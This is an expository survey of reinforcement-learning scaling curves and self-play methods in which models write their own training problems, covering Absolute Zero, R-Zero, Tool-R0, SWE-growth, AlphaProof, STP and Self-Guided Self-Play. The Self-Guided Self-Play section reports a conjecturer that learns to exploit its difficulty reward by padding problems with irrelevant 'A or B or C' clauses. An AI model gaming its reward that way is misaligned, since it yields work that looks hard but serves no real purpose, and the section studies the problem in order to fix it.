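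### The sigmoid curve

More computation does not raise accuracy indefinitely. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how it levels off. For a fixed model and a fixed set of questions, the success rate R after training computation C followed

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ),

where R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. As an illustration, take R₀ = 0.31, A = 0.61, B = 2 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours. The success rate is 0.46 after 5,000 hours, 0.55 after 10,000, 0.59 after 20,000 and 0.605 after 40,000. Each doubling buys much less than the one before.

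Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. They measured success on 1,000 questions held out from the training collection, so the prediction covers new questions of the same kind.

Several choices raised the ceiling:

- **Numerical precision.** Generating answers and training on them use different software, which calculates slightly different probabilities. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.
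- **The loss function.** Two newer formulas for turning rewards into weight changes reached a much higher ceiling than a popular older one.
- **Longer answers and larger batches.** Both slowed early progress but won in the end. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated even while scores on the held-out questions kept rising.
- **Model size.** A much larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of its reinforcement learning computation.

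Other choices mainly affected training speed, such as how to average the loss over answers, how to rescale the rewards, and how to overlap generation with training. The division is not strict, though. When the researchers undid one choice at a time in their final recipe, in most cases the ceiling hardly moved and the main effect was slower training, even for the loss function and the precision fix. This suggests that a good recipe can make up for one weak part.

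A plateau in a single run is therefore poor evidence of a limit on the method. KataGo's month-long stall similarly turned out to depend on its learning rate. But a higher plateau on this curve does not settle the pass@k dispute, because the curve measures average success per attempt, which can rise even if the model can't solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

It can also be hard to tell early whether a run is approaching a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the sigmoid and a logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, to performance against computation over the first 200 steps of two runs. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over that range. When the runs continued to step 350, the one on mathematics alone stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while the one on mathematics and programming levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics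 and less so for programming and planning.

Cheng and colleagues note that in April 2026 Meta, a frontier developer, published a post on its Muse Spark model reporting that training scores rose with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps. This indicates that further training was still improving the model. It does not show how much of the model's reasoning Meta kept as training data or whether a later model learned from it. DeepSeek's sample counts provide this information for R1.

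## Absolute Zero, R-Zero and other models that write their own problems

In STaR, ReST-EM and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, models generated their own solutions, but people had written most of the problems. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to remove the need for human-written problems by using a conjecturer, which writes problems, and a solver, which attempts them. Both usually start as copies of the same language model, and sometimes one network does both jobs.

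Self-play in Go automatically keeps the difficulty at the right level, but a model that writes its own problems has no similar safeguard. It could keep writing trivial sums or questions that have no answer, so its reward has to steer it towards useful problems.

### Rewarding problems of middling difficulty

Usually, the solver attempts each new problem several times, and the conjecturer's reward depends on p, the share of attempts that succeed. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward to 1 − p, or to zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − 2|p − ½|. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the full reward when p is between 25% and 75%, less outside that range, and nothing if every attempt fails.

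| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Tool-R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 (one in eight) | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

Problems that the solver always or never solves earn little or no reward, because attempts with identical results leave it nothing to compare. If the solver's success rate is p, the variance of a reward that is either 1 or 0 is p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. R-Zero's reward also peaks there. Absolute Zero's reward is higher for harder problems, as long as the solver occasionally succeeds.

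A problem can also be difficult without being useful for training. For example, an ambiguous question may split the solver's answers evenly and earn R-Zero's full reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which studies tool use, argues that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is, not whether a problem requires tools or would improve the solver's use of them.

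### Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero trains one model in both roles, using puzzles about short Python programs. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, so that an input of 3 gives an output of 7. Hiding different parts produces three kinds of task:

- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
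- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it. Any input that works is correct.
- **Induction.** The solver sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that fits them. The program must also work on pairs that the solver has not seen.

A Python interpreter checks the answers. It also runs each proposed program to find the true output, and rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results when run twice. The model can therefore propose a puzzle without knowing the answer. The puzzle can still be hard to solve, because predicting what a program will do without running it can take a lot of reasoning.

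To encourage variety, Zhao and colleagues include some of the model's earlier puzzles in the prompt and ask for a different one. They supplied a single starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say the loop could have started without it.

They tested the trained models on programming and mathematics problems written by people:

| Base model | Programming, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
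|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0% → 55.2% | 27.5% → 38.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5% → 31.6% | 3.4% → 6.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.4% across mathematics and programming, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained by reinforcement learning on human-written problems. In mathematics alone, it was well behind the best of those models, which scored 45.8%. The transfer to mathematics is still impressive, because mathematics scores rose more than programming scores even though the training loop contained only code puzzles.

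The "zero" in the name refers to the reinforcement learning stage. The base models had already trained on large amounts of human text and code, and the results depended heavily on the choice of base model. Llama gained only 3.2 points on average, and its final score was far below every Qwen model's starting score. Reinforcement learning on human-written mathematics problems improved Llama only slightly more, so the choice of problems was probably not its main limitation.

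Some of the gains in mathematics may also reflect ability that the base models had but rarely showed. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter coding model scored lower in mathematics than the 7-billion one, yet it finished ahead. Absolute Zero raised the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B to 38.4% in mathematics, but the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 37.0%.

### R-Zero and the majority vote

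R-Zero writes mathematics problems in ordinary language, so a code interpreter can't supply the answers. The solver answers each problem ten times, and the most common answer becomes the answer key. In R-Zero's reward, p is the share of the ten answers that match this key.

In each round, the conjecturer trains against a frozen solver and then writes 8,000 problems. R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and the solver trains on them. This filter removes the most reliable answer keys. If all ten answers agree, the majority answer is probably right, but R-Zero discards the problem as too easy. If only four agree, R-Zero keeps the problem, even though the correct answer may be among the other six. With an exact checker, the answer key is just as accurate for harder problems.

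Huang and colleagues measured the damage by sampling 200 problems from each of the three rounds and treating GPT-4o, a stronger model, as the source of correct answers. They also gave each set to the first-round solver to see whether the problems were getting harder.

| Round | Accuracy of the voted answers | Score of the first-round solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 69% | 53% |
| 3 | 63% | 47% |

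The problems became harder, and by the third round more than a third of the answers in the answer key were wrong. This figure is approximate because GPT-4o, which was used to check the answers, also makes mistakes.

Training on this flawed data still helped at first. Over three rounds of R-Zero, Qwen3-4B's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1%. Training the same base model on human-labelled problems gave almost the same result, 49.0%. Two rounds of R-Zero followed by training on the human data reached 51.3%. R-Zero beat Absolute Zero on these tests (49.1% against 46.4%) despite its less reliable judge, perhaps because it trained directly on mathematics.

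The improvement did not last. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round, and the 4-billion-parameter model declined later, falling to 46.5% in the fourth.

### Why the problems narrowed

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) continued R-Zero for five rounds, and Qwen3-4B's mathematics average dropped from its peak of 49.1% to 42.9%, erasing nearly all of the improvement. Qwen3-8B's average fell less, from 54.7% to 53.1%, and remained above its starting score of 49.2%.

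They attribute the decline to a lack of variety that R-Zero fails to detect. R-Zero penalises a problem if its wording resembles that of others in the same batch, but it doesn't compare the problem with those from earlier rounds. The conjecturer can therefore reuse old problems that earned high rewards. GPT-4o judged 71% of new problems equivalent to earlier ones at first, and 84% by the end.

Comparing wording also misses problems that differ only on the surface. Suppose a farm has 20 chickens and rabbits with 56 legs between them, and the question is how many are rabbits. A question about how many of 20 motorcycles and cars with 56 wheels are cars shares few words with it, but requires the same two equations and has the same answer, 8. A solver can practise on hundreds of such variations without learning a new method.

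R-Diverse keeps a record of problems from every round and penalises new ones that are too similar. It compares the problems' underlying methods. A separate coding model translates each problem into a short program, replacing "rabbits" or "cars" with generic variables, and another model converts the programs into lists of numbers that can be compared. The solver also revisits some old problems so that it doesn't forget how to solve them.

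With these changes, Qwen3-4B reached 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five. Without the record of earlier rounds the final score was 49.6%, and without the comparison of methods it was 50.5%. R-Diverse still uses majority voting, so mistaken labels can't be the whole explanation for R-Zero's collapse. But the repair was only partial, since GPT-4o still judged 53% of the new problems to be repeats at the end. Five rounds are also too few to show whether the improvement would continue. A related failure has occurred in much longer runs of self-play in theorem proving, where the conjecturer stops producing useful problems.

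*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* applies a similar approach to following instructions as well as to mathematics and coding. It treats a model's ability as its performance in a competitive game against itself. The experiments use Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions before self-play began. Li and colleagues cite the paper among the evidence that self-play on reasoning tends to level off or deteriorate after a few rounds.

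### Tool-R0 and model size

Tool-R0 trains models to use software tools, for example by filling in the fields of a flight-booking function. The conjecturer writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct tool call. A program checks that the chosen tool is on the list, that the call fills in every required field and that its values appear in the request. The program can't check whether the call does what the user wants, so Tool-R0 also relies on the solver's judgement and on agreement between the solver's attempts.

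After three rounds, the average score on five tests had risen as follows:

| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.9% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.0% | 48.5% |

The two smaller models gained the most, whereas in Absolute Zero the larger models did. When Acikgoz and colleagues extended training to five rounds, the smaller models typically peaked around the third and some then declined slightly, while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving steadily. The researchers suggest that small models reach the limit of what they can learn sooner. This fits R-Zero's results, but neither study ran long enough to show where a much larger model would stop improving.

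Tool-R0 also directly tests whether the conjecturer needs to learn. The 1.5-billion-parameter solver reached only 41.7% with a frozen conjecturer, and 43.5% with one that learned but received no reward for suitable difficulty. Adapting the problems to the solver therefore added about six points, although most of the improvement was possible without it.

Using one network for both roles reduced the score to 30.4%. Absolute Zero worked well with a single network, so separate networks may be necessary only for some kinds of task. People also helped Tool-R0 by choosing the subject areas and controlling how often each came up. Without such instructions, a conjecturer tends to settle on a few familiar kinds of request.

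### Problems from documents and real code

Liu and colleagues argue that self-play keeps improving a model only if the data it generates keeps adding information the model can learn. A conjecturer could get such information from documents instead of relying only on its own knowledge. SPICE ("self-play in corpus environments"; Bo Liu, Chuanyang Jin and colleagues, 2025), which *G-Zero* (2026) cites, bases its problems on a collection of documents. If the conjecturer can see a document and the solver can't, the answer can come from the text instead of from the solver's own majority vote. The SPICE researchers report that this kind of self-play improves reasoning.

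*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a similar idea to search agents, which look up information before they answer. Its conjecturer writes questions with answers that the system can verify, and its solver answers them using a search tool. The resulting agents match or exceed strong agents trained on curated questions and answers. In both systems, a model writes the questions, but much of the knowledge in them comes from outside the training loop.

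Real software can supply both the code for new problems and the tests to check the solutions. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 101 issues from code repositories. A conjecturer inserts a bug into working code, and a solver tries to repair it. The bug counts only if it makes designated tests fail while other tests still pass. The repair succeeds only if the failed tests pass again and the others still pass. The answer key therefore doesn't deteriorate as it does in R-Zero, although the tests can still miss mistakes.

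It was difficult to get a useful training signal from these tasks. In an early trial, the solver made four attempts at each of 63 tasks. It failed every attempt on 47 tasks and succeeded every time on 3, so 79% of the tasks showed no difference between attempts for reinforcement learning to use. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once.

SWE-growth uses this stronger model as a fixed teacher. When the solver fails every attempt but the teacher succeeds at least twice in four, the solver trains on the teacher's repairs. It then tries the tasks again, and reinforcement learning uses those on which it sometimes succeeds but still does worse than the teacher. The table shows the results after the final round, for repairing real software (SWE-bench Pro) and for general work in a computer terminal (TerminalBench), on which the model did not train:

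| | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play without the teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with teacher demonstrations | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |
| Teacher | 38.5% | 42.1% |

Self-play without the teacher gained only 1.4 and 2.1 points, and these gains are uncertain because scores varied by one or two points between evaluation runs. The solver also had some outside help, because it first trained on examples from another model, Kimi K3.

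SWE-growth did better, and selecting tasks by the gap between solver and teacher helped more than adding demonstrations. But the results without the teacher were much weaker, and they are the closer precedent for the best existing model, which has no stronger model to learn from.

### Starting without a pretrained model

All these systems begin with a model that has learned from human text. In September 2026, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed that as well. They started two networks with random weights and trained them together:

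1. A generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language.
2. A computer runs the programs, each of which outputs a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255).
3. A learner trains to predict each byte from the ones before it, just as a language model learns to predict text.
4. The generator receives a reward for programs that help the learner improve.

The programming language can in principle express any computation. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so the generator doesn't have to learn grammar before it can produce usable data. The researchers added ten shortcuts for common operations, several of which appear in programs that people write.

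A reward for difficulty alone would fail here, because a program that outputs random bytes is as hard to predict as possible and teaches the learner nothing. The researchers instead calculate how training on a program's output would change the learner's weights. They compare this with how the weights have changed over roughly the second half of training so far. The reward is

r = |⟨∇L, P·(θ_past − θ_now)⟩|,

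where ∇L describes how the learner's prediction error on the output depends on its weights, θ_past and θ_now are the earlier and current weights, and P adjusts for the size of the training steps. The angle brackets measure how well the two changes line up. If the learner has already mastered the pattern, ∇L is close to zero. If the output is noise, ∇L is unlikely to line up with earlier progress. A high reward requires something that is still unfamiliar but builds on what the learner has been learning.

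The generator soon found programs that produce recognisable mathematical sequences, including Fibonacci-like ones within 512 rounds. None of 164 million randomly written programs, enough for more than 150,000 rounds, produced a Fibonacci-like sequence.

To find out whether any of this helped with natural data, Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on text, images, sound and other data that it had never trained on. They measured its loss in bits per byte, where lower is better and guessing evenly among all 256 values gives 8. These are the results for learners with one million parameters:

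| Test data | Self-play | Randomly written programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| 8-bit audio | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |

Self-play was better on every type of data, but its predictions of text were still poor. A loss of 5.34 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely characters. Large language models trained on human text typically score below 1 bit per byte, although they are thousands of times larger. On DNA, guessing uniformly among the eight possible symbols would give a loss of 3 bits.

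The improvement with more computation was predictable. Across models of different sizes, the loss L followed

L = E + A·C⁻ᵇ,

where C is computation, E is the level that the loss approaches, and A and b are constants. For text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about a quarter of the remaining gap between L and E. Published values of b for ordinary pretraining on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. Self-play therefore closes its gap at least as quickly, but it approaches a higher value of E. General patterns such as repetition and nesting can come from computation alone, whereas English spelling and facts about the world cannot.

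The learner never trained on natural data, but the researchers used its scores on text and DNA to choose training settings, which gave it a little information about that data. A simpler method, training on sequences from randomly generated grammars, did better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and audio.

Self-play may be more useful as preparation for ordinary pretraining. Cowsik and colleagues trained a model with 24.4 million parameters on natural data, starting from either random weights or weights produced by self-play. With the self-play weights, it needed 320 million tokens of audio instead of 496 million before it stopped improving, and 421 million tokens of images instead of 588 million. These savings don't count the computation used for self-play, and the difference in loss had shrunk considerably by the end of training. All the models had fewer than 25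 million parameters, so the experiments don't show whether self-play would still help at the scale of a modern language model.

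## AlphaProof and self-play in formal mathematics

R-Zero's answer keys became less accurate as its problems became harder, because the answers came from the solver's own majority vote. Formal mathematics avoids this problem because a program verifies every step of a proof written in the language Lean, and it is as reliable on a hard theorem as on an easy one. Lean is therefore the closest equivalent for language models to the rules of Go, and several groups have used it to build training loops like AlphaZero's.

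### Lean as the rules of the game

A Lean user states a theorem and then applies tactics, short commands that change the list of remaining goals. To prove that some prime number is larger than n, the user might first define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, which leaves the goal of showing that p is larger than n. Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't work in the current state. Once no goals remain, a core program called the kernel checks the complete proof.

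Lean thus determines the exact position after each move and whether the player has won, as the rules do for AlphaZero. But unlike in Go, the number of possible moves has no fixed limit, because a tactic can be almost any text. A prover also needs a supply of theorems to work on, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. Finally, a prover has no opponent whose strength rises with its own.

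Lean can check a proof but can't determine whether the theorem is worth proving. It accepts a proof of 217 + 58 = 275 as readily as a proof of a deep result, and it accepts a correct proof of a statement that someone has mistranslated from English. Software can screen out some worthless statements. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 files of existing mathematics, of which only 3,776 were valid and non-trivial. According to *Beyond Correctness* (2026), *LeanConjecturer* used one Lean tool to look for statements already in Lean's library and another to find those with easy automatic proofs. But a statement can be new and hard to prove and still be of no interest to anyone.

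### How AlphaProof trained

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. Its 3-billion-parameter network trained first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

Training also required a large set of theorems. People had written few problems in Lean but many in ordinary language, so the researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate these into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, partly by producing several translations of each.

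The translator improved through a loop much like STaR. It translated problems that experts had already translated, and AlphaProof tried to prove its version equivalent to the expert's. Successful translations were added to the training data, which grew from about 7,000 examples to 70,000. The final system still translated only 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems correctly on the first attempt.

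These mistakes did less harm than R-Zero's wrong answers. A mistranslated problem differs from the one its author intended, but it is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean correctly checks the result.

The main loop then ran as follows:

1. A scheduler picks a statement and tells the system at random either to prove it or to disprove it. It favours statements that are new or that the system solves only some of the time, and allows longer searches after failures.
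2. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A tree search uses both to explore possible proofs.
3. Lean checks the result. The system keeps successful proofs and disproofs and discards failed attempts.
4. The network trains on the steps of the successful attempts, mixed with 10% human steps from Mathlib.

AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's search to handle tactics that split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need proofs. It scores the state by only the subgoal with the longest proof. If one subgoal needs three tactics and the other seven, the state's value is −7, whereas a split into two subgoals of five tactics each would score −5. This rewards the system for dividing problems evenly. The search also prioritizes the subgoal that looks hardest, since proving the easy ones is useless if the hard one can't be proved.

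Training used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took more, about 100,000 TPU-days. Performance on problems outside the training set improved consistently, and the network learned much of what the search had found. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far longer searches.

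By the end, AlphaProof had proved or disproved most of its training statements. Further progress with this loop would presumably need harder ones.

### Practising on variants of a single problem

When a long search fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem and variants of it. Gemini writes the variants in Lean, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. Promising variants serve as starting points for more, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network trains on these and the original problem with the same loop as before.

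Hubert and colleagues tested this on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates:

| Average computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

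The result in the last row is about 15 percentage points higher than that of the 12-hour search, but it took 1,000 times as much computation. AlphaProof eventually solved about three-quarters of the Olympiad problems in algebra and number theory, but only 20% of those in combinatorics. The Olympiad set excluded geometry because Mathlib lacked many of the necessary concepts.

### The 2024 Olympiad

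In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems. They scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

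AlphaProof had help from experts, who translated the problems into Lean by hand, and from Gemini. For each problem that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers and AlphaProof tried to refute them. AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% of those to another, but only 7% of those to the hardest. Each of its three proofs then took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, far longer than contestants get.

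The result is still strong evidence that AlphaZero's method can work outside games. The problems were new, the researchers had frozen the system before seeing them, and two mathematicians gave the proofs full marks under the official rules. But the training set was built from a million problems written by people. Hubert and colleagues also note that competition problems draw on a fixed set of known concepts, whereas research mathematics keeps adding new ones. They consider mathematical taste, the sense of which ideas are interesting, an open question.

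### STP and conjectures from solved theorems

Without new theorems, expert iteration soon runs out of proofs to learn from. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more than 20,000 CPU-days to run expert iteration on Lean Workbook, a large collection of problems translated into Lean. They proved 13.2% of the statements, and 98.5% of the proof-search computation produced no proofs.

One remedy is to keep adding problems written by people. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes how Goedel-Prover combined automatic translation with a series of provers, each trained on the proofs its predecessors had found. This closely matches the idea of models generating their successors' training data, although the problems still came from people.

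Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, had the model write new theorems as well. STP stands for "self-play theorem prover", and a single model acts as both conjecturer and solver:

1. The model sees a theorem it has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (a smaller result) that the proof uses. It writes a related conjecture.
2. It makes 32 attempts to prove each conjecture and each unproved statement in the original collection, and Lean checks them.
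3. As a solver, it trains on correct proofs of statements that it proves less than half the time.
4. As a conjecturer, it trains on conjectures that it proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. The proof must also use the lemma.

For example, from the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, the model produced the conjecture that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive whole number n. The conjecture is harder to prove, but similar techniques work.

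Dong and Ma also tried to keep the conjectures useful. They removed the 20% whose proofs were shortest relative to their statements, since a long statement with a short proof is often needlessly complicated. They then gave more weight to conjectures resembling the unproved statements, so that the model would not concentrate on a single topic.

After 48 rounds and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of the statements in Lean Workbook, more than twice the earlier figure. Many of the remaining statements are false or lack a necessary assumption. Dong and Ma examined 20 of them by hand and judged only 7 provable, which suggests that even a perfect prover would reach only about 54%, though such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

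The two percentages come from different models and amounts of computation, so they don't isolate the effect of the conjectures. In a fairer comparison using Isabelle, another proof checker, STP and expert iteration started from the same partly trained model and made the same number of attempts per round, and STP proved more statements.

At one point in that run, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts on the unproved statements succeeded. The model proved at least 47% of its own conjectures, which gave it far more to learn from. Including the conjectures in the final training data also raised scores on separate tests of school and university mathematics by 2 to 3 points.

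*LeanConjecturer* reports that STP's conjectures nonetheless tend to cluster around particular topics, and that its training is unstable. To avoid the effects of this instability, Dong and Ma produced the final model by retraining the base model on STP's initial training data and the correct proofs it had found for harder statements.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran their self-play loop for 200 rounds to find out why such loops stop improving. They argue that the conjecturer learns to exploit its reward. If it is rewarded only for difficulty, it eventually writes difficult problems that teach the solver nothing useful.

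Self-Guided Self-Play starts with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a Lean model with 7 billion parameters, which act as solver, conjecturer and guide. The goal is to solve as many as possible of 3,323 target problems, chosen to be hard for earlier provers. In each round, the conjecturer writes a simpler, related problem for each unsolved target. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new problem, and Lean checks every attempt. The guide scores the new problems for quality.

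STP builds on theorems it has already proved, whereas Self-Guided Self-Play works backwards from theorems it can't yet prove. The conjecturer's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide.

If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, R_solve is 1 − s. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide's score is

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

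Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero.

Suppose the solver proves a new problem in two of its eight attempts, and the guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. R_solve is 0.75, so the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. The solver proves another problem only once, so R_solve is higher, at 0.875. But this problem combines many unrelated claims and gets a 4 for complexity, so its reward is zero. A reward based only on difficulty would have been higher for the second problem.

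### What the long run achieved

Bailey and colleagues compared their self-play method with the best of three reinforcement learning methods that trained only on the target problems. They fitted a sigmoid curve to the share of targets each method had solved at least once. The fitted ceiling was 7% higher for self-play, which passed the other method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. Their method also overtook STP after about 1 million generated attempts.

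After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times larger, did with four attempts at each. This doesn't show that the small model is better at mathematics in general, because it had practised on these particular problems and the large model had not. The small model made about 1,900 attempts per target, including its attempts on the new problems.

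Reinforcement learning alone failed to solve 1,346 of the targets in 4 million attempts. Self-play solved nearly 10% of these, but it had 8 million attempts. The comparison also favours self-play because the researchers selected problems that reinforcement learning had failed to solve, and some of those failures may have been bad luck. Still, self-play made steady progress on these problems from the start of its run.

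All these figures are for problems the system trained on. They show that self-play can help a model solve a fixed set of hard problems, but provide little evidence about whether the model gets better at other problems. STP's results on separate tests are more informative about that.

### Removing one part at a time

The researchers also ran versions with parts missing or changed:

| Version | What happened to the new problems | Targets solved |
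|---|---|---|
| Full method | Stayed similar in form to the targets | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Became long and artificial | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Conjecturer does not learn | Solver soon mastered them | Fewer than without the guide, but more than reinforcement learning alone |
| No guide, and conjecturer does not see the targets | Difficult but irrelevant | No more than reinforcement learning alone |
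| Different training formula for the solver | Conjecturer earned too little reward to learn | Same ceiling as that formula without self-play |

Without the guide, over 80% of the new problems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The solver needs to prove only one part of such a statement, so a conjecturer can make it difficult by surrounding the provable part with irrelevant ones. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Training without the guide produced more solvable problems than the full method but solved fewer targets.

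The guide had only a small effect on the final result, however. The gap between 67.1% and 65.5% is only slightly larger than the roughly 1.1% uncertainty in the fitted ceilings. The full method stayed ahead throughout training, so the benefit is probably real. Showing the conjecturer the targets appears to have mattered more, since the version with neither the targets nor the guide gained nothing from self-play.

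A conjecturer that doesn't learn can't degenerate, but it runs out of useful problems. As the solver improved, more and more of the conjecturer's problems became too easy to learn from. AlphaProof's training on variants also uses a fixed model to write problems, but it avoids this shortage, at least for a few days, by producing hundreds of thousands of variants.

The last version used CISPO, a training formula that Khatri and colleagues had found to give a high performance ceiling in ordinary reinforcement learning. Here it caused entropy collapse, in which the solver's answers become less varied, and the solver then tended to succeed on all eight attempts at a problem or on none. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it could not learn. Bailey and colleagues preferred a formula that trained only on correct proofs of problems the solver proves at most half the time, and that kept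 the solver's answers varied.

The guide's judgement came partly from the researchers, who read the generated problems during a long trial run and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 2,048 examples to teach the guide the right output format, and GPT-5 mini helped remove impossible targets. The guide did not learn while the solver trained, but Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will require one that does, because the kinds of problem that help the solver will change as the solver improves.

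### When the supply of theorems can keep growing

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out conditions under which a conjecturer and a solver could keep expanding what they can prove. They model all theorems as points in an infinite network, where two theorems are linked only if every possible solver has a similar chance of proving either one.

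A theorem counts as known if the solver's success rate on it is at least p. The solver's chances of proving two linked theorems can differ by at most p/2. If p is 0.5, the solver can prove any theorem linked to a known one at least 25% of the time, so 16 attempts will find a proof with about 99% probability. The loop picks random theorems linked to known ones, has the solver prove them, trains it on the proofs and repeats.

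Whether this leads to rapid growth depends on the shape of the network. Take any finite group of theorems A. Let deg(A) be the total number of links its members have, counting a link twice if both ends are inside the group, and let |∂A| be the number of links that lead out. Chen and Li require a constant κ such that, for every group,

deg(A) ≤ κ · |∂A|.

In other words, a fixed share of the links must always lead to something new. If so, the number of known theorems after t rounds is, with high probability, at least a constant times

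((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ,

where ε is the largest share of its training theorems that the solver may fail to learn. In a branching network where every theorem has four neighbours and no path leads back to its start, κ is 2. With ε at 5%, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round and doubles roughly every four rounds.

The condition fails if the theorems form a single line, each a slight variation on the one before, because a stretch of a thousand theorems then has only two links leading out. It also fails if theorems form dense clusters with few links between them, because a random step nearly always stays inside the cluster. This resembles the failures in STP and R-Zero, where the conjecturers kept generating the same kinds of problem.

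Chen and Li propose measuring a solver's knowledge of a clustered network by how many theorems lie within a few steps of one it can prove. A solver that can prove six theorems in one cluster scores lower than one that can prove three in each of two clusters. They design a conjecturer that favours steps towards new clusters, and prove that it explores certain idealised networks faster than random steps do.

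The theory specifies what a self-sustaining loop would need but doesn't show that mathematics provides it. It assumes that the conjecturer can always find neighbours that the solver can prove, which is much of what the experiments have struggled to achieve. The count also treats all theorems alike, so it could grow forever through simple sums, without any new branches of mathematics.

### AI mathematics in 2026

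AI systems have since surpassed AlphaProof's Olympiad result. Chen and Li mention some that reached gold-medal level and others that helped with open research problems.

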